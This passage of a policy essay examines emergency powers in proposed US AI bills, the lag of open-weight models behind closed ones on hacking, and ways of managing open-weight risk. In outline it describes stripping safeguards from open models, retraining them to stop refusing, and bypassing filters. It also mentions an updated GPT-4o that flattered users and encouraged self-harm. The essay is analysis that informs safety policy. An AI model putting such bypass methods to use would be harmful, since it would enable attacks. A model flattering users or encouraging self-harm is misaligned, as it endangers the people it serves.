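Hashim and colleagues welcome all three bills and judge that SAFE goes furthest. It would require models to meet government safety standards, and could hold developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Most of SAFE would take effect only 18 months after it became law, but the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. The sponsors' November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises "due process"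 and reserves the emergency power for serious and immediate danger.

Appeals work differently under MONITOR because of its licensing system. A company challenging an emergency order wants a court to lift a restriction on a model that people may already be using. A company that cannot get a licence has nothing on the market yet, so it loses sales every week the case is delayed, while the government loses nothing. Courts would have to rule quickly for an appeal to be of much use.

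### The June order under FRONTIER's rules

FRONTIER's July text has the most detailed rules for blocking a model and appealing the block, and applying them to the Anthropic case shows what a statute could fix. Trahan's revision may have changed some details.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) allows two kinds of emergency order. The Secretary can issue a provisional order after only a preliminary decision that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. He must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent, in which case he must explain why in writing. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding that includes its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

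Anthropic would have been better off. The Secretary would have had to describe the danger with reasonable precision, state the conditions for lifting the order and identify any way to fix the problem. Congress would have received a copy within three days. At a hearing, Anthropic could have seen the information Lutnick had relied on, and he would have had to show that the evidence supported the order.

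The company would also have had better arguments about the risk. A handful of minor flaws that the government already knew about falls far short of the 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in the bill's definition. Sacks's description of a working cyber weapon might meet the test, since the July text covers help with cyber weapons that is "not publicly available". Anthropic would presumably have replied that the public could get the same help from GPT-5.5. It is unclear whether that is a good answer, because elsewhere the text disregards information available only from other AI models.

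But Anthropic would still have had almost no chance of getting to a judge. Under the July text, no court may review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law is unconstitutional. The hearing before the final order takes place in the Secretary's own department, under an officer he can choose, and he may take up to 30 days to decide. The 18-day episode would have fitted inside the 45 days. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse and never issues a final one, its legality may never come before a court. But he can't issue a second provisional order against the same conduct without materially different facts.

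The July text is also meant to stop a president from going around these rules. It makes emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to declare any other such action unenforceable. This restriction would probably have covered the June letter if Commerce had described the danger as catastrophic. But an official could give a different reason, such as keeping useful technology away from Chinese military intelligence, which was one of the letter's two grounds. An official could also make a request instead of issuing an order, as the government did with OpenAI, and a company that agrees to a request is unlikely to sue.

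### Speed and fairness

The government sometimes needs to act quickly, because people can use a way around a model's safeguards within hours of learning about it, while a normal rulemaking takes months. Some secrecy is also justified, because an order that explained exactly how the bypass worked would teach it to attackers. If the government had been right about Fable, waiting for a public hearing would have been a serious mistake.

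A few days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block a model that independent assessment finds unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. On 12 June the company repeated that it supported such a power, under a statute and a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company that sells models has reasons to prefer a slow and careful process, but its critics in the Senate wanted much the same thing. Gillibrand and her colleagues worried that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models, which would then look cheaper and more reliable.

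Reviewing models before release avoids some of the conflict. Nobody yet depends on an unreleased model, so officials can take a few weeks to review it without interrupting work at a hospital or a bank. But every new model has to wait, including the great majority that turn out to be acceptable. Regular approvals also give officials more opportunities to favour one company over another than an emergency power does. Some problems will appear only after release, as the bypass of Fable's filters did, so a government with a good review system would still want a power to act quickly.

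A short time limit is the obvious protection, and FRONTIER's 45 days seem too long. American courts often face a similar problem when asked for an urgent order without the other side present. They can grant one, but under the federal rules it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. A statute could let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model immediately but require him to show a judge his evidence within a week or two, in private if necessary. This requirement would reduce safety by almost nothing, because the model would be off the market in the meantime.

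It would also help to require the government to treat similar models alike. Anthropic's strongest complaint was that GPT-5.5 could do the same things and stayed available. Officials could have checked this by giving GPT-5.5 the same code and prompts, which would probably have taken a day. Under such a rule, if the results were the same, they would have had to restrict both models or neither, or explain the difference. FRONTIER's July rules on emergency orders don't require such a comparison.

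## How long can a dangerous capability be kept from spreading?

A government can block only the models of developers within its reach, and other developers keep working, so a restriction mostly delays the spread of a dangerous capability. For hacking, recent measurements put the delay at about four to seven months, which is how far the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones. A large software company can repair a lot of code in four months, but it takes longer to introduce new rules on DNA orders or develop most medical defences.

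### Why catching up gets cheaper

The best model of each year tends to cost more to train than the last one, yet the cost of matching any particular model falls fast. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, gave an early analysis of what this means for dangerous capabilities. They split training into two conversions:

performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(investment))

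Better chips provide more computing operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from each operation. As a result, more developers can afford a given level of performance each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A developer with a fixed budget also gets a better model each year, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore stay ahead even as others reach the leaders' previous level.

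The rates they cite allow a rough calculation. AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates halve the cost of matching a model about every six and a half months. Meanwhile, the computing that went into the largest models doubled about every six months, so spending on them doubled roughly every eight months after allowing for cheaper chips. For a leading model that costs $100 million to train today, this gives:

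| Years from now | Training the best model | Matching today's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $280 million | $28 million |
| 2 | $800 million | $8 million |
| 3 | $2.3 billion | $2.2 million |
| 4 | $6.4 billion | $0.6 million |

These rates are from before 2023, and image recognition is very different from hacking, so only the general pattern is relevant here. The cost figures also exclude data and skilled engineers, which a small developer may find harder to get than chips.

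AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives newer figures for the cost of running a model, comparing prices on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released four months later, cost $6.12. If prices kept falling at that pace, then a year after Opus 4.6 came out, the same task would cost about $1. The drop was far larger in the other pair, from $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 28 cents for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro five months later. These are advertised prices, which partly reflect how much profit each company wants, and two pairs are too few to establish a trend.

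The leaders' growing advantage means that dangerous capabilities should appear first at a few large companies, where officials can look for them. But an attacker doesn't need the best model. Toner distinguishes between policies that target the frontier and policies that target a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Officials can follow the frontier by watching the few most expensive models, but to keep a fixed capability scarce, they have to watch more developers every year.

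### How far behind open-weight models are

Several groups have measured the gap, using different tests. AISI's July estimate came from 70 short hacking tasks and simulated networks, including The Last Ones. For *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, AISI tested a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI on three better-defended networks. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026) used an index of hacking tests compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

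Two other measurements cover general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch's general index, which combines many benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a similar index from another company.

| Measured by | What the tests cover | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
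| AISI | Simulated network attack | July 2026 | just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking tests | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Three newer simulated networks | December 2026 | about 5 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General ability | December 2026 | 3 months |

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag differ partly because they measure the lag on different dates. Raschka put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind on 4 November, when its weights were published. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because a month had passed without a better open-weight model. The open-weight models Raschka lists were between 64 and 175 days behind at release, with the longest lag for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model.

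The size of the gap also depends on what counts as catching up. Edwards and Emberson get four months by counting an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the closed one is not significantly better. If the open-weight model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's, the gap is six months. Their data also show an average difference of 8 points on the index, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, as estimated by Epoch AI.

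Results also depend on the length of the task. GLM-5.2 performed like a four-month-old closed model on AISI's short tasks, but like an almost seven-month-old one on The Last Ones, a test network that requires a sustained attack. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill to continue or has lost track of its plan.

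The general indexes probably make the gap look too small. Edwards and Emberson point out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The leading closed developers also have unreleased models. AISI's estimate probably makes the gap look slightly too large, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models.

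Even a gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's testing body, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

None of these measurements can show how long today's newest capabilities will take to spread, because they all describe the past. AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. Epoch AI had placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, so open-weight models could have fallen much further behind, but they seem not to have. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concluded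 in December that the gap had broadly held.

A model can also become dangerous before it fully catches up. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete working attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress the danger of an open rival. Lee and Barry's index seems to place GLM-5.3 further back, with a lag of six to seven months. Counting back that far from its August release gives a date before Mythos Preview existed. The two findings don't really conflict, since a model may be able to build such attacks without being as good at it as Mythos Preview. For a hospital with old software, it matters more that attackers can now download this ability than which model is better.

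### Ways to catch up

A developer without access to a restricted model can train its own. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai made GLM-5.3 better at finding flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Hacking suits this kind of training because a computer can check whether an attack worked, so the developer doesn't need a stronger model or a human expert to mark every attempt.

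Keeping a capability secret or restricted at one company barely delays its spread if another company develops it independently at about the same time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview in the same month, and the two companies separately found December's weaknesses in cryptography.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, saves a developer much of the trial and error, but the developer has to be able to query the stronger model. Limiting who can use a model therefore slows down imitators as well as attackers. Mythos Preview was harder to distill than a chatbot open to millions because it had only a small group of users. Once a company sells access to a model to the public, it has to spot the customers who are collecting answers to train a rival, and these customers can spread their requests over many accounts.

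Someone who steals a model's weights gains its capabilities immediately, but nobody else does unless the thief shares the weights. A foreign intelligence service would have little reason to share them, so the capability might reach only an organisation that already employs skilled hackers. The theft would matter far more if someone later published the weights.

Open-weight developers can themselves delay the spread of a dangerous capability. Z.ai was worried enough about GLM-5.3 to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model's safeguards and gave selected security partners access. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques still got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time.

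### What limits on chips can delay

Limits on chips make computing scarcer or more expensive for a developer, but they don't stop algorithms from improving. Suppose export controls leave a developer with a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given capability every nine months, the developer reaches that capability 18 months late. That is a long delay compared with the gaps in the table, but to keep the developer behind permanently, the controls would have to keep its computing growing more slowly than its rivals'.

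American limits on chip exports to China have not kept dangerous hacking abilities from spreading within months. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models despite the limits. The controls may still have helped, because without them Chinese developers might be level with the frontier or ahead of it.

Chip controls are even less useful against someone who runs a model that has already been trained. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt on one of its simulated networks costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker can rent that much computing without owning any advanced chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year or less.

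Toner makes a similar distinction. She thinks export controls are useless for stopping people from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. So they address concerns about who leads in AI better than concerns about terrorists.

### Trying to stop the spread altogether

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper includes a plan to keep malicious actors from ever getting AI they could use to cause a catastrophe. Toner describes three parts of the plan. Governments would track advanced chips to restrict their spread, possibly with controls built into the chips' firmware. Developers would secure the weights of models that people could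 misuse, and add safeguards that make the models less likely to help with attacks. The paper treats the race between great powers separately and proposes a form of deterrence for it.

Restricting access to chips makes it hard to train a rival model, and keeping the weights secret means an attacker has to use a service whose safeguards may block the request. Nuclear non-proliferation similarly controls both materials and secrets.

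Toner objects to keeping the three measures in place indefinitely, not to the measures themselves. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could start with large enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI is similar because computing that once filled a data centre may fit on a gaming computer a few years later. By the fourth year in the calculation above, matching a $100 million model costs about $600,000. Preventing that would mean monitoring thousands of companies and universities, and some would probably still succeed.

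Some supporters of non-proliferation would reply that intrusive monitoring is better than an engineered pandemic. But they would still have to explain how monitoring would work against a group that has a few computers and has already downloaded the weights.

Another reply is that the leaders can use their better models to defend everyone else. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in computer security, where an advanced model can find flaws before attackers exploit them with a weaker one. They are more doubtful about biotechnology, where attackers may have the advantage even if defenders have better models. They want governments to watch for capabilities that heavily favour attackers and develop ways to restrict them early. Toner agrees that better models can help with defence, but doesn't think this makes indefinite restriction a good goal.

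The practical disagreement is often smaller than it sounds. Toner finds that many people who call for non-proliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two, or are mainly worried about AI escaping human control. She supports such delays and says her argument doesn't apply to loss of control. But she reads Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as calling for indefinite restriction.

### The adaptation buffer

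Toner prefers to treat the gap as an "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Giving vetted defenders early access is one way to use the buffer, but many useful measures don't involve AI. Her examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning how an economy would recover from a major cyberattack, screening DNA orders, and stockpiling protective equipment.

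*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. The paper divides adaptive measures into those that avoid a harmful use, those that defend against it when it happens, and those that remedy the damage afterwards. For an attack on a hospital's computers, a law against hacking might deter the attacker, a software update might block the attack, and a backup copy of the patient records would limit the damage. The backup works whichever model the attacker used, if any. Unlike a restriction on access, it does not become less useful as more people get a dangerous model.

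Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers and governments can delay wide release, and researchers can get better at forecasting which dangerous capabilities are coming. She admits the buffer may still be too short. Several new threats could arrive at once, or there could be no buffer at all because someone discovers a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

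### Is a few months enough?

Firefox is the most encouraging case. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that, after getting access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, its team had been working around the clock since February. Mozilla made these repairs well before an open-weight model had similar abilities.

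Users also have to install the repairs. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, largely to protect people who update slowly (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). Those months alone could use up most of the buffer. Browsers are also among the easiest programs to update, while a factory may have to stop production to update the software on its machines.

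AI has also made the delay between writing a fix and installing it more dangerous. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A software maker can use the buffer to clear out old flaws, but it will keep finding new ones, and each published fix gives attackers a clue. Once the buffer ends, the software maker has to get fixes to users within days, or hide them until the update is ready.

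Volunteers who maintain open-source software have fallen much further behind. Anthropic's ledger still listed few of its findings as fixed in early November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. For much of this software, repairs had barely started when the buffer ended.

The effects may already be visible. Britain's NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, soon after GLM-5.3's weights were due for release, although the timing alone doesn't prove a connection. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) writes that people were calling the next month "Black October" after many critical flaws became public. Lambert thinks the strain on emergency response teams looks like a sign that the system is working, because more people are now trying to repair the internet. He expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off.

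Many organisations could protect themselves by following the NCSC's ordinary advice, but they have had it for years and many have not followed it. A few more months of delay will probably make little difference to them unless they also get money, staff or a legal duty to act.

Screening DNA orders takes longer, mainly because governments are slow to make it compulsory. President Biden's order of October 2023 called for screening rules. About six months later, the White House published a framework that applied only to federally funded buyers and gave them roughly another year to comply. The process took about 18 months, and within weeks of the deadline President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

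Protective equipment is quicker to buy, unless governments all try to buy it at once, as they did in early 2020. Masks keep for years and work against many airborne diseases, so a government can stockpile them before anyone knows what the threat will be. Vaccines are much harder to prepare in advance. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was extraordinarily fast, but the wait was still much longer than any gap in the table.

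Nobody has published a comparable measurement for biology, and AISI says its hacking results can't be applied to other fields. The general indexes give a rough idea of the delay. In Edwards and Emberson's data, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scores about the same as OpenAI's o3, a leading closed model from April 2025. Active Site's laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, and by the time it published its results in 2026, anyone could download a model of roughly the same general ability.

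That trial found no clear danger, so nothing was lost this time. But a government that waited for such a trial to show clear uplift before buying masks or requiring DNA screening could act after the buffer had run out. Toner argued in 2025 that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI was reporting that its models were close to being able to do so. Masks and screening are useful even if AI adds nothing to the danger, so governments lose little by starting before the evidence is complete.

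## What can be done about models that anyone can download?

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. The developer can stop offering the model, which makes it harder to get, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show this. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and people were soon downloading them more than three million times a month. If that model had had a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a repaired version, but nobody would have had to switch to it.

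The developer also can't see what people do with those copies, so account monitoring and identity checks no longer work. Safeguards shipped with the weights offer little protection against a determined user, who can run the model without any separate filter and train it to stop refusing requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House's China committee, puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing.

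*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that once one person removes a model's safeguards, that copy can spread to many users. Staff of Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, helped write the framework. It argues that the danger from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining such models takes a lot of computing and skill. This is only partly right, because although the hardware for a top model can cost millions of dollars, an attacker can cheaply rent enough of it for a single attack.

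### What a release adds

Since nobody can take a release back, the main decision has to come before it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that this decision should consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and models already allow. A model that only repeats what Wikipedia has about a virus adds nothing, however alarming its answers look. The paper sets out six steps, and one of its examples is sexual images of real people made without their consent:

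1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out. Here it is mostly individuals and online groups, who alter pictures of people they know or of public figures.
2. Establish how much of this happens without open models. People had long used Photoshop for it, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. List the existing defences. Social media companies can remove the images, and a charity helps them coordinate.
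4. Look for evidence that open models make things worse. They do, because users can adapt them to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then use the adapted model. A closed developer can block such requests.
5. Ask how easily defences could adapt. Image models run on a phone or a laptop, so recalling them is hopeless, but websites can refuse to distribute versions made for this purpose.
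6. State the assumptions. Even if future models have good safeguards, people will go on misusing the old ones.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk is considerable, but they judged it low for automated searches for software flaws. They reasoned that attackers already had other tools, no one was known to have successfully used an open model for such searches, and defenders could use the same models. They said this judgement depended on defenders keeping their better access to the best tools and investing in using them.

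That second conclusion is out of date, because Britain's NCSC found that attackers now use cheap open models. The method still works but would now probably give a higher estimate, mainly because of the speed and scale of the attacks.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. An incomplete study may still be correct about the danger, but it doesn't by itself show that open models increase it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the marginal risk against the benefits and covers only threats that somebody has thought of.

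### Many small increments

A series of releases can add up to a large risk even if each one adds little. Suppose a new open-weight model comes out every two months, and each raises the chance of a serious attack by 10 percent compared with the model before it. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release made little difference. After two years the chance has more than tripled, and after four it is almost ten times the original level.

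Marginal risk is a reasonable test, but the result depends on what a release is compared with. A single developer should compare its model with those already available, because withholding it prevents little harm if people can download something equally good. A government making a rule for every developer should compare a world with all the releases to a world with none of them. The laws in California, New York and Illinois go some way towards this by not counting other AI models as existing sources of information.

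However, no government can bind every developer. If the United States stopped American companies from publishing weights and Chinese companies carried on, much of the risk would arrive anyway, a few months later at most. A realistic estimate of what an American ban would achieve has to account for the Chinese models that would still come out. An agreement covering both countries would justify a much stricter rule than either could justify alone.

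### Testing the worst case

A developer that tests only the model it plans to publish learns only how that model behaves with its safeguards intact. OpenAI therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could before releasing the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one from scratch.

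The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions and on spotting errors in laboratory instructions, and taught it to search the web more effectively. For hacking, they had it practise on security puzzles.

The resulting model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and beat it by one point on the other. In biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than an open-weight DeepSeek model that could also search the web. It did worse than human experts at correcting laboratory instructions, and worse than o3 at hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the modified model did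 not reach the "High" danger level in either field. OpenAI then published the original model.

This is a much better test than counting refusals, and it would be reasonable to require it before any release of powerful weights. It still has limits. The researchers didn't retrain the rival open-weight models in the same way, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. They could use only the methods available in 2025, while anyone who downloaded the model can also try methods invented since. And OpenAI judged what the model added by comparing it with existing open-weight models, which lets small increases accumulate from one release to the next.

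Tse and colleagues want open-weight developers to leave a wider margin of safety, stopping at a lower level of capability than closed developers, who can reduce some of the risk with filters and bans. Their framework also urges developers to consider how well society could cope with misuse. The framework is voluntary, and it appeared months after Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

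Another approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous material. OpenAI tried a version of this with gpt-oss, for which it removed some hazardous text from the training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full biology data, and found no clear difference in biology performance.

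O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered training data much more thoroughly and got a much better result. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. A list of technical terms flagged about 8 percent of the documents, and the strictest version of the filter removed all of these. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored many of the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training. The filtered models did far worse on the biology relevant to weapons, and as well as the unfiltered model on other tasks.

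The researchers then tried to teach the models the material that had been filtered out of their training data. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Retraining on harmless text weakened the other safeguards in the study but had no effect on the filtered models.

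Each 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $100 to rent. The researchers think good training text would be harder to get. Theirs came from a project whose datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make, and that material was fairly harmless. An attacker who wanted text about actual weapons might need an expert to write it, and such an expert may not need the model.

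The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of such material, reduced this problem. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find those documents can read them without the model, so the model may add little help. A beginner might still benefit from having the model explain them.

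Researchers have since tried to make the removed knowledge harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training data and also repeatedly pushed the model away from the unwanted knowledge during training, using ordinary medical papers as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. In a model with a billion weights, restoring the knowledge took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. The model performed somewhat worse on the material it was supposed to keep, though this trade-off improved in larger models.

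These models are tiny compared with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced unwanted knowledge more in larger models, but the largest model tested had only 1.8 billion weights. Nobody has publicly shown that the same holds at the frontier, where a model may be able to work out missing facts from related ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also reports earlier findings that filtering out harmful material can make it harder to teach a model to refuse the right requests.

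Developers of biological models already filter their training data. The data for Evo 2, which works with DNA, leaves out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the data for the open version of the protein model ESM3 leaves out many viral proteins. This filtering makes the models less useful to virologists. Some training methods can produce two versions of a model, one with the sensitive ability and one without it, so a developer could publish the version that lacks the ability and give vetted users access to the other.

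Filtering looks much less useful against hacking, which is so closely tied to ordinary coding that Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can limit a model's ability to hack. So filtering, the most promising technical safeguard, suits biology better than hacking, even though people are already misusing open models for hacking and the danger from current models in biology is still uncertain.

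### The fight over Chinese models

Technical safeguards work only if the developer wants to use them, and the strongest open-weight developers are in China. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower cost. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 American officials had considered responding to such models by putting Chinese developers on the Entity List (a Commerce Department list of companies subject to trade restrictions), issuing a security warning, making American hosts liable for breaches, or using supply-chain rules. Colleagues who didn't want to hold back innovation blocked all four measures. The idea of a ban came back after Kimi K3's release.

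The threat of a ban had at least two motives. Officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models, which China's commerce ministry flatly denied (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). Officials also feared that criminals would use such models for hacking. The evidence for this fear was weak in July. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) says that a joint British and American test placed Kimi K3's hacking ability significantly below that of other frontier models. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, had closed most of that gap by December.

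The technology industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts on its website. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outsiders can find faults in open models more easily, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions".

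More than 230 companies and organisations signed the letter, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Many have an interest in the outcome because they sell chips or cloud services to people who run open models, or use such models themselves. The House committees questioned one signatory, DoorDash, about its use of Chinese AI. These interests don't make the arguments wrong. Companies have used models that were already public to repair thousands of flaws, which supports the claim about defenders. But the letter contains no evidence that defenders gain more than attackers, and they probably don't when an organisation fails to install updates.

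Anthropic didn't sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout. In a statement for the company, Amodei denied that it had ever advocated such a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed keeping advanced chips away from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

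Amodei also disputed the letter's optimism about defence. He worries that attackers will have a strong advantage in biology, and wants tests to settle such questions before models are released.

Requiring the same test for all models would affect closed and open-weight developers differently. If a closed model was found to be good at designing pathogens, its developer could still sell it with filters and vetted access. An open-weight developer with the same result would have to remove the ability or keep the weights private. This isn't unfair in itself, because the risks really do differ, but it would benefit Anthropic, whose main products are closed. Even without a ban on open weights, mandatory testing could have much the same effect as a ban for frontier models.

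Others without Anthropic's commercial interest reached similar conclusions. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every model, wherever it comes from, to pass safety tests before companies can offer it on the American market. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea, but says that doesn't mean open models should escape duties to reduce risk.

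The White House has not imposed a ban. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), its unpublished framework for testing new models says that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no new Entity List action over distillation as of mid-October. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, was already on the list, and anyone can still download its models. So a listing doesn't by itself keep a model out of the country, although it may deter some business customers.

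### Hosts and business users

Once weights are public, the companies that run models for other people are probably the best remaining place to act. Few users own enough hardware for the largest models, so most must rent it. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish general cloud providers, which may not know what their customers are running, from specialist hosts, which offer particular models and know which ones people use. Specialist hosts could filter requests, check identities and ban suspicious accounts, much as closed developers do. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also describes firms that provide access as often the best point of control.

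The liability rule that the White House considered in 2025 would have put pressure on hosts, but it targeted Chinese models regardless of their capabilities, so it would have covered a harmless Chinese translation model but not a dangerous American one. A capability-based version would apply to any open-weight model whose hacking or biology capabilities passed a threshold. Hosts would then have to provide safeguards for the few models that need them and could offer the rest without restriction.

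Attackers could still use a foreign host or their own machines. The extra money and effort wouldn't deter a state's intelligence service, but many criminals use whatever is cheap and convenient, so the rule might stop a fair number of them with little burden on honest customers. It would work less well each year, as models with the same abilities become small enough to run on ordinary computers.

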